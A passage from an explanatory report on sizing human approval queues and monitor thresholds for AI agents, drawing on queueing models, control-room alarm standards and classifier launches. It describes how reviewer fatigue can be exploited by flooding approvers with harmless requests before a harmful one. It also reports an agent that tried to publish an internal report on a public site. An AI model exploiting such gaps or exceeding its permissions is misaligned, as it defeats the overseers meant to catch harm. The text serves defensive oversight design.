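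Approvers who hurry miss more dangerous actions if they needed the extra minute to spot the danger. People notice the delay before they notice the misses.

Bartolucci and Vivo argue that checking less can be a rational response to a queue. In their model, people review AI-generated drafts, and each minute they spend on one draft delays the others. To keep the combined cost of errors and delays low, a reviewer should skip any draft whose chance of containing an error is below a threshold:

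$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, which rises as the queue gets busier. κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. In one worked example, a riskier mix of drafts raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. Risky drafts need more checking, the extra checking makes the queue busier, and the reviewer responds by letting more drafts through unread.

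The invented firm's average alert has a 4% chance of being true, so a reviewer using either threshold would skip it. But a destroyed database would be a far larger loss than the errors in the example, and a larger loss lowers the threshold. The model describes what a reviewer should do under certain assumptions, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test it on real reviewers.

Pharmacies provide some measured evidence, but it is weak. *Identifying dispensing errors in pharmacies in a medical science school* recorded errors in 2.6% of prescriptions at the adult outpatient pharmacy of a hospital complex in Trinidad. At most four pharmacists worked there, serving about 254 patients in eight hours, and more than 100 patients were sometimes waiting. The error rate was 2.3% in the children's pharmacy and 1.2% in the inpatient pharmacy. However, the three pharmacies serve different patients, and the study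 counted mistakes in filling prescriptions, not in approving them.

*Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* surveyed pharmacists in Nebraska, a third of whom said they had been involved in an error in the previous six months. The pharmacists attributed most of the errors and near misses they described to workloads that made them rush and check badly. Their recollections can't show how much the workload contributed, because people can easily blame a busy day for a mistake that had another cause.

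Reviewers who work faster don't always miss more. The English mammogram readers sped up during long sessions without finding fewer cancers, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Neither study measured the effect of a growing queue, so how much it affects approvers remains uncertain.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If approvers get worse as their workload grows, sending them more actions could make a system less safe. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated this in June 2026 for *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and fixed rules and a language model together scored the risk of each. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

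The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, depending on the simulation. Each review after that lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reached 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
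| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than sending 64% to 72% of them. This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If the reviewer's accuracy had stayed constant, reviewing everything would have been safest.

The percentages don't apply to a system where danger is rare, because 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. At the invented firm, nearly all the extra reviews would be of harmless actions, so the safest share would probably be far lower than 64%. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. Turan found that an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one.

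### What control rooms settled on

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long had to deal with overloaded operators, and their engineers have agreed on limits. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws these from two standard references. One is the American standard ISA-18.2. The other is EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users, which published a fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The 2021 guidance cites the third edition, and its main limits are:

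- An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average. More than two is poor.
- An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five. The system should be in flood less than 1% of the time.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

An operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond, so the average limit is one alarm every ten minutes. That rate would leave the operator no spare time, and alarms that came at random times would pile up. The limit therefore makes more sense as a maximum than as a comfortable workload.

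Many plants have far exceeded it. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports averages of five to nine alarms every ten minutes across several industries, and the daily totals it lists imply rates as high as 14. More than a third of the alarms were labeled high priority, which makes the label much less useful.

The invented firm's approver receives more than four alerts every ten minutes, but a two-minute check takes much less work than bringing a plant under control. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would cut this to one alert every ten minutes, the target for control rooms.

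Accident investigators have found overloaded alarm systems at several plants. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident.

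The alarms were only part of the problem at Milford Haven. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the operators' displays gave them no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The Energy Institute describes a similar problem at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which sounded 300 to 400 times a day, or two to three times every ten minutes. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute.

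Even precise alarms can flood an operator, because one fault can set off many true alarms. The chemical engineers' guidance therefore calls for tracking peak alarm rates separately from averages, and warns that most alarm systems fail during a plant upset, when operators need them most. An approval queue could fail in the same way if a hostile web page misled many agents at once. The approver would face the longest queue when an unusually high share of the alerts were true.

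Engineers often start by fixing the few alarms that sound most frequently. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of the plant's alarms and changed another 15%, and the average alarm rate fell by 26%.

### Adding approvers or changing the order

If a firm can't reduce the number of alerts, it can add approvers. Besanson uses the standard formula for several approvers who share one queue:

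$$\text{wait before review} = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

*c* is the number of approvers, μ is how many alerts each clears per hour, and λ is how many arrive per hour. *P*<sub>wait</sub> is the chance that every approver is busy when an alert arrives. The formula rests on the same assumptions about random arrivals and review times as the single-approver formula.

With two approvers at the invented firm, an alert has about a 26% chance of having to wait. The average wait is 28 seconds, so the whole hold lasts about 2.5 minutes. Adding the second approver shortens the hold as much as cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.4% would. Each approver would be idle more than half the time, which keeps the queue short. The firm could also use some of that time for better reviews. If both approvers spent three minutes on each alert, the average hold would be about five minutes.

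But hiring may not keep pace with the agents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a fixed cap on how much work reviewers accept, shows that if demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the share of cases that people review has to fall towards zero. If the firm's agents doubled their output, the same approvers could review only half the share they did before. The rest would have to go through an automated check, run unreviewed or not run at all.

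Ranking alerts by risk doesn't change the average wait, only which actions wait longer. If the firm's single approver always took the riskiest fifth of alerts first, those actions would be on hold for about four minutes and the others for about 18.

A good reason to review the riskiest actions first is that the approver may be more alert then. Without that benefit, it isn't obvious that they should go first when the hold is blocking, because a dangerous action does no harm while it waits, but a harmless one may be delaying other work. In Turan's simulation, if the reviewer who tires after 25 reviews saw all the dangerous actions first, about 37% of them would run instead of 57%, even with every action under review. That would take a perfect ranking, which no monitor can provide. A firm whose approvers don't tire much could instead rank alerts by how much work depends on them, and give the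 risky ones more time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which sending people only selected cases detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than sending them every case, at a 1% false-positive rate. This supports being selective about what people review, but it comes from one comparison at one setting.

Batching, in which an approver decides on several alerts together, saves time if the alerts are similar, such as 20 requests to run the same test. But if the firm's approver waited for ten alerts before reviewing any, each batch would take about 23 minutes to fill, and alerts would wait ten minutes on average for their batch to fill. Grouping alerts that are already in the queue avoids this delay. Approving a batch with one click is also risky, because at a precision of 4%, about a third of random batches of ten would contain at least one dangerous action.

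When none of this is enough, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Pausing agents costs money, but it keeps the backlog from growing and doesn't force reviewers to rush. They also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch, which would show whether a queue was short because reviews were careless.

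### When nobody answers in time

A timeout limits how long an action can wait, but the firm still has to choose what happens when it expires. The hospital in Shanghai releases the prescription, whereas Besanson would refuse the action. In one of the paper's examples, the system denies any purchase order of €50,000 or more that a manager doesn't approve within ten minutes.

With a ten-minute limit at the invented firm, about one alert in ten, or 20 a day, would expire before the approver reached it. If the system then released the held actions, nearly one dangerous action a day would run without review. If it refused them, it would block about 19 harmless actions a day. At a false-positive rate of 3%, about a quarter of alerts would expire.

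Besanson argues that a hold is useless if the system releases actions whenever approvers are overloaded. Releasing them also hides the problem, because people complain when the system refuses their work but seldom when it lets the work through. If the system refuses an action instead, an agent may resubmit it and lengthen the queue.

The right time limit for review depends on the kind of hold. Besanson would set it by how long an action can still be undone, which suits actions that run during review. A blocking hold keeps the action from running until it is approved, so the limit should depend on how long the work can wait.

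Neither timeout works well for actions that can't wait at all. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, inspectors expect pharmacists in American hospitals to review nearly all drug orders before anyone dispenses them, with an exception for critically ill patients whom a delay could harm. Such an exception works better than automatic release after a timeout, which depends on how busy the pharmacist is rather than on the patient's condition.

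## Choosing the threshold, and choosing between blocking and advice

The number of alerts that reach an approver depends on the monitor's threshold. Suppose the invented firm lowers its threshold. The monitor now detects 90% of dangerous actions instead of 80%, but its false-positive rate rises from 2% to 6%. Each day it would flag one more dangerous action and about 400 more harmless ones. If every flagged action is held, the change makes sense only when catching one more dangerous action justifies holding about 400 more harmless ones.

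The average precision makes that exchange look better than it is. After the change, about 1 in 68 of all alerts would be true, but only 1 in 400 of the added alerts would be.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector's *ROC curve* shows its detection rate at each false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Some dangerous actions look nothing like ordinary work, so a monitor can catch them with few false alerts. The hardest to detect look so much like harmless actions that a monitor can catch them only by flagging many harmless actions too.

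Lowering a threshold to catch the last few percent of real events can sharply increase false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tested two image-recognition models. With thresholds set to miss 5% of fires, the false-positive rate was between 1.2% and 3.0%. With thresholds set to miss 1%, it reached 19.1% for one model and 21.9% for the other under the worst of three alarm rules. That rule ignored small detections, but some images showed only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, so the threshold had to be almost zero to catch them.

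The two models also needed different thresholds to reach the same 5% target, 0.277 for one and 0.420 for the other. So a firm can't copy a threshold from one monitor to another, and should set it again whenever the monitor changes.

The best threshold depends on the base rate and the cost of each kind of mistake. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) gives an example in which failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. On a simulated air force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions at a false-positive rate of 0.015%.

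The same detector would be useless if intrusions were much rarer or much more common. Below about one intrusion in 15 million sessions, the best policy is to ignore every alarm. Above about one in 140, the best policy is to treat every session as an intrusion, because the detector misses 28% of intrusions and each miss does so much harm. With a perfect approver, the invented firm should respond to alerts if a dangerous action does more than 25 times as much harm as holding a harmless one. If a dangerous action does more than about 4,900 times as much harm, the firm should hold every action, because two of the 9,792 unflagged actions are dangerous.

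*Removable Defects* (2026) draws on Chow's rule, an older version of this result, to argue that the threshold should depend on how harmful each of the two mistakes is, so operators must be able to change it as the stakes rise. An agent that moves from a test environment to a live payment system needs a lower threshold, even if the monitor is the same.

Designers who fear misses set the threshold low. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, a language model released in June 2026, because it worried that someone could use the model to help develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many almost certainly harmless ones. It expected this to frustrate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed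 the release by weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and the number of biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in its tests. Raising the threshold could also have produced that fall, but it would have let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, which would mean fewer false alarms at any given miss rate, but it did not publish miss rates for the two versions.

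### A rule for blocking or advising

Once the monitor has flagged an action, whether to block it or only warn the operator depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the flagged action is harmful, which is the monitor's precision.
- *H* is the harm it does if it runs.
- *D* is the cost of holding a harmless action, including the delay to any dependent actions.
- *c* is the chance that an approver stops a harmful action that the monitor has held.
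- *a* is the chance that a warning alone leads the operator to stop it.

If the firm blocks, it suffers the harm when the approver misses a harmful action, and pays for the delay when the action was harmless. If it only warns, it suffers the harm whenever the operator carries on with a harmful action. Ignoring the time people spend on reviews and warnings, the expected costs per alert are:

$$\text{blocking: } p(1-c)H + (1-p)D \qquad\qquad \text{advice: } p(1-a)H$$

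Blocking is cheaper when

$$p(c-a)H > (1-p)D$$

The left side is the extra harm that blocking prevents, and the right side is the cost of holding harmless work. At the invented firm there are 25 false alerts for each true one, so *H* has to exceed 25*D*/(*c* − *a*).

Suppose a warning stops one harmful action in ten, so *a* is 0.1. With a careful approver who catches 90% of harmful actions, blocking is better if *H* is more than about 31 times *D*. With a tired approver who catches 20%, *H* has to be more than 250 times *D*, because blocking delays just as much harmless work but prevents much less harm. If holding a harmless action costs $20, the firm should block actions that could do more than $625 of damage if the approver is careful, or more than $5,000 if the approver is tired.

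Better warnings also weaken the case for blocking. The doctors in the Seoul emergency department heeded 13 of 28 appropriate alerts, or 46%. If the firm's operators heeded warnings at the same rate, *H* would have to be more than 57 times *D* for blocking to be the better choice, even with the careful approver.

If *c* is no higher than *a*, blocking can't do better than advice, no matter how great the harm. *c* could be this low if the approver knows less about the action than the operator does. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. That is below the 10% assumed here for a warning, but nobody had told the testers that those commands looked suspicious.

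### When to refuse outright or use an automated check

If the harm is great and the approver is unreliable, advice is a poor answer too. The firm could refuse every flagged action instead. Refusal stops all the harmful ones, but it also costs more than a hold when the action was harmless, because the operator has to find another way to do the work or give it up. If *R* is the cost of refusing a harmless action, refusal beats a blocking hold when

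$$p(1-c)H > (1-p)(R-D)$$

A second automated check is another option. In Anthropic's March tests, the careful second pass upheld 89% of the true alerts it reviewed and about 5% of the false ones. The table applies those rates to the invented firm, assuming that *R* is five times *D* and that the automated check takes no time. Each row compares a warning, one kind of review and outright refusal:

| Who reviews held actions | Warning is best if *H* is | Review is best if *H* is | Refusal is best if *H* is |
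|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver (*c* = 0.9) | Below 31*D* | 31*D* to 1,000*D* | Above 1,000*D* |
| Tired approver (*c* = 0.2) | Below 139*D* | Never | Above 139*D* |
| Automated check (*c* = 0.89) | Below 8*D* | 8*D* to 1,080*D* | Above 1,080*D* |

Sending the action to a tired approver is never the best choice here, because whenever the harm is large enough to justify a hold, refusing the action is better still. The automated check is worthwhile at much lower stakes than a person because it clears most false alerts without delaying the action. But its 89% figure comes from a small test, and the firm's own monitor may send it harder cases.

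The results also depend on how easily the operator can do the work another way. If refusing a harmless action were 50 times as bad as holding it, even the tired approver would be worth having for harms between 250 and about 1,500 times *D*. This might apply to deploying a new service, which has no safer substitute.

### Review capacity as a second limit

The rule treats *c* and *D* as fixed, but both can change with the threshold. A lower threshold sends more alerts to the queue, which raises *D* because holds last longer, and may lower *c* because approvers hurry. At a false-positive rate of 6%, the firm's monitor would raise about 76 alerts an hour. If each approver clears 30 an hour, the firm would need at least three. If it has only one, it can't use that threshold, whatever the ratio of harm to delay.

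A firm can also decide first how many false alerts its people can handle, then choose the threshold that catches the most danger within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses it for a system that listens for hazards a vehicle's cameras can't see. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on the false-positive rate produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving.

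Those hourly figures come from about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, so the lowest represents only six alarms. Still, a seemingly strict limit of 1% meant roughly one false alarm a minute because the system checked the sound so often. A firm should set its limit in alerts per person per hour and work back from that to the false-positive rate.

Delay also matters when the monitor only advises. Yue, Cakanyildirim and Ryu, in *A Queuing Formulation of Intrusion Detection with Active and Passive Responses*, compare cutting off a suspicious connection immediately with leaving it open until someone investigates. A longer queue for investigation makes false alarms more harmful if the system cuts connections, and gives an intruder more time to do damage if it leaves them open.

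High stakes don't always favour blocking. *Intrusion prevention in information systems* (2007) reached this conclusion with a model in which the choice also depends on how quickly alarms accumulate and clear. If an investigator can look at a connection within a minute and the damage takes an hour to become serious, leaving the connection open may be better, even though the eventual damage would be large.

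*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes affect its later actions. In the model, people should review everything if an average unreviewed action does more harm than a review costs. If it does less, they should review nothing when mistakes don't spread, but it may be best to review some actions when mistakes do. In one example, where the harm is a third of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that all actions are equally risky, so a firm with a useful monitor could do better by choosing which fifth to review.

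### Two thresholds

The firm can warn the operator when the monitor's score passes a lower threshold and block the action when the score passes a higher one. *Improving Intrusion Prevention Models* proposed such a hybrid for computer security, partly to reduce the number of false alarms security officers had to handle.

Suppose that 40 of the firm's 208 daily alerts have high scores, and that these include six of the eight true ones. The other 168 alerts include the remaining two. If *H* is 50 times *D*, *c* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.1, the daily costs are:

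| Policy | Harm that gets through | Cost of holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about all 208 | 360*D* | 0 | 360*D* |
| Block all 208 | 40*D* | 200*D* | 240*D* |
| Block the top 40 and warn about the rest | 120*D* | 34*D* | 154*D* |

Blocking on every alert is better than warning on every alert, but splitting the alerts between blocking and warning is better than either. Splitting them also cuts the approver's work from 26 alerts an hour to five, which would shorten the queue and leave more time for each review. But a second threshold would achieve little if the true alerts were spread evenly among high and low scores.

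### Waiting for a second signal

Some policies wait for more evidence before acting. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and a monitor with the firm's error rates checks each user's actions. Each alert multiplies the odds that a user is an intruder by 40, so the first raises the chance from 0.1% to about 4%, and a second raises it to about 62%.

That calculation assumes false alerts are independent, and often they aren't. A backup program that triggers an alert tonight will probably trigger another tomorrow, and the second alert provides almost no new evidence. Waiting for a second alert also gives an intruder time to act. If the monitor detects 80% of hostile actions, it will flag both of the first two only 64% of the time, and by then both will have run.

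*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long to wait before acting on a signal. The optimal policy is hard to use in practice, so the paper also offers a simpler, "myopic" one. A related paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), uses "myopic" for a policy that minimises only the current period's expected cost. In simulations, the first paper's myopic policy did better than several common rules, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a set number of signals.

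Waiting for a second signal before blocking suits harm that builds up over many actions, such as repeated attempts to guess a password, but it is the wrong policy when one action can do all the damage. A firm that waits can still issue a warning at the first signal.

### An urgent drug order, a file edit and a leak

The rule gives very different results for different actions, even with the same monitor. In the examples below, *c* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.1.

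For an urgent drug order, a delay may do as much harm as the mistake the alert is meant to prevent (*D* = *H*). Blocking is then better only if at least 56% of the alerts are right. For a routine order, a delay might do a hundredth as much harm, and about 1.2% would be enough. A hospital could therefore block a drug combination in an outpatient clinic but only warn about it in an emergency. The alert in the Philadelphia trial, which delayed treatment for four patients, did not distinguish between urgent and routine orders.

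A warning about an urgent order should probably interrupt the doctor. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found support from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. The studies of passive alerts it covered were all positive, but none was randomised. However, requiring a response did not help in the other Philadelphia trial, on warfarin and anti-inflammatory drugs.

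A file edit is at the other extreme if version control keeps the old copy. If undoing a bad edit takes five minutes and a hold lasts 15, blocking is better only if more than 79% of the alerts are right. An advisory hold or a log entry is enough, as long as someone notices the bad edit before other work depends on it.

Commands that look similar may differ in whether they can be undone. Version control can restore only work the user has saved to it. Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the repository before any command that could discard changes not saved there, so the classifier can distinguish a harmless reset from one that would destroy work.

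Publishing private data does immediate, irreversible harm, while a delay usually does little. If *H* is 10,000 times *D*, blocking is worthwhile at any precision above about 0.01%. At the firm, even actions that the monitor did not flag carry a higher risk than that, about 0.02%. If publishing is as risky as the firm's other work, the firm should have someone approve every public release, flagged or not. Anthropic's documentation describes how to add such a human checkpoint when an agent sends code to a shared repository or proposes a change.

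Holding public releases for approval works only if they are rare enough for the approver to stay careful. Otherwise refusal is safer, particularly when the agent has a private alternative. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next. The right response in such cases depends on the destination, since sending code to the team's own repository is routine but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak.

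### Responses between blocking and advice

Some responses make a false alert less disruptive without giving the operator the final say. One is to carry out the action in a form that someone can undo, such as moving files to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them. The agent can continue, and a reviewer can restore the files during that week. This lowers both *D* and *H* in the rule. It doesn't work for messages or payments once they have left the organisation, although a system can delay sending them for a few minutes.

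Such designs need reviewers who can act on what they find. Reid and colleagues recommend giving them the authority to roll back staged actions, pause a workflow or take away an agent's access to a tool. Taking away one tool can contain a problem while the agent continues the rest of its task.

Another response is to let a weaker system handle the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when Fable 5 launched, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and the user received a notice of the switch. The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

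The harm from a false alert is then the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which is small for a simple question. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter for Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?", which the older model could presumably answer just as well. A drug researcher who needs the stronger model loses much more, and Anthropic still diverted professional requests in areas such as virology and toxicology after the August update.

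Switching models reduces harm only if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. A weaker model is less useful to someone designing a weapon, but it can do just as much damage by deleting a database, so switching would be a poor substitute for holding an agent's commands. Some questions are also too dangerous for any model to answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pass some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and block others.

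Users also need to know when a switch has happened. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to some requests about training advanced language models, with no notice to the user. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 after strong criticism. Hiding a restriction makes false alerts hard to find, because users who don't know about it can't report it as a mistake.

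### What official guidance asks for

Under current guidance, organisations should match oversight to risk, but they must choose the threshold themselves. Experts from governments, companies and universities met in Singapore in May 2026 for the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The resulting guidance on AI agents is based on the view that people can't approve every action in a long task, so it calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People should also be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through controls it can't tamper with.

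The same guidance allows organisations to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Proving this takes a lot of evidence when dangerous actions are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a firm would need to check about 3,000 actions in a row without finding a dangerous one. For fewer than one in a million, it would need to check about three million.

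The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which are defined by their purpose or the product they belong to. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

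Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which amounts to a blocking hold with two approvers. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

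Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 14 of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

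### When people can't agree on the costs

The rule needs values for *H* and *D*, and firms often have neither. Ulvila and Gaffney suggest starting from industry surveys and then studying the organisation's own losses and response costs, because other firms rarely share theirs. A rough estimate may be enough, since precision matters only near the point where the answer changes. At the invented firm, with the careful approver, blocking beats advice whether the harm is 200 or 500 times the cost of a hold.

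Harms are easier to rank than to weigh against delay. When Anthropic had a model grade real sessions, the scale ran from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Such a scale can help a firm decide which actions to examine first, but the firm can't use it to work out how many hours of delay it should accept to protect the database.

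For catastrophic harms, it may be impossible to estimate *H* even roughly. If *H* is large enough, the rule favours blocking almost any action, however unlikely the harm. Anthropic's first biology classifier came close to doing this. Its false alarms fell on students and doctors who asked harmless questions, while the benefit was protection from an attack that may never have happened. People can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether that trade-off is fair.

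Reviewers may not agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had a language model judge 125 agent actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The model judged 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Overall agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers might disagree more or less than simulated ones, but the actions included ordinary choices on which real teams also differ, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server.

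Turan also had to decide how to weigh the errors, and counted letting the most dangerous actions run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. A lower ratio would have allowed more actions to run automatically. Because the ratio can decide the result, a firm should record who chose it and why, and involve in the choice both the people who would suffer the harm and those who would wait for approval.
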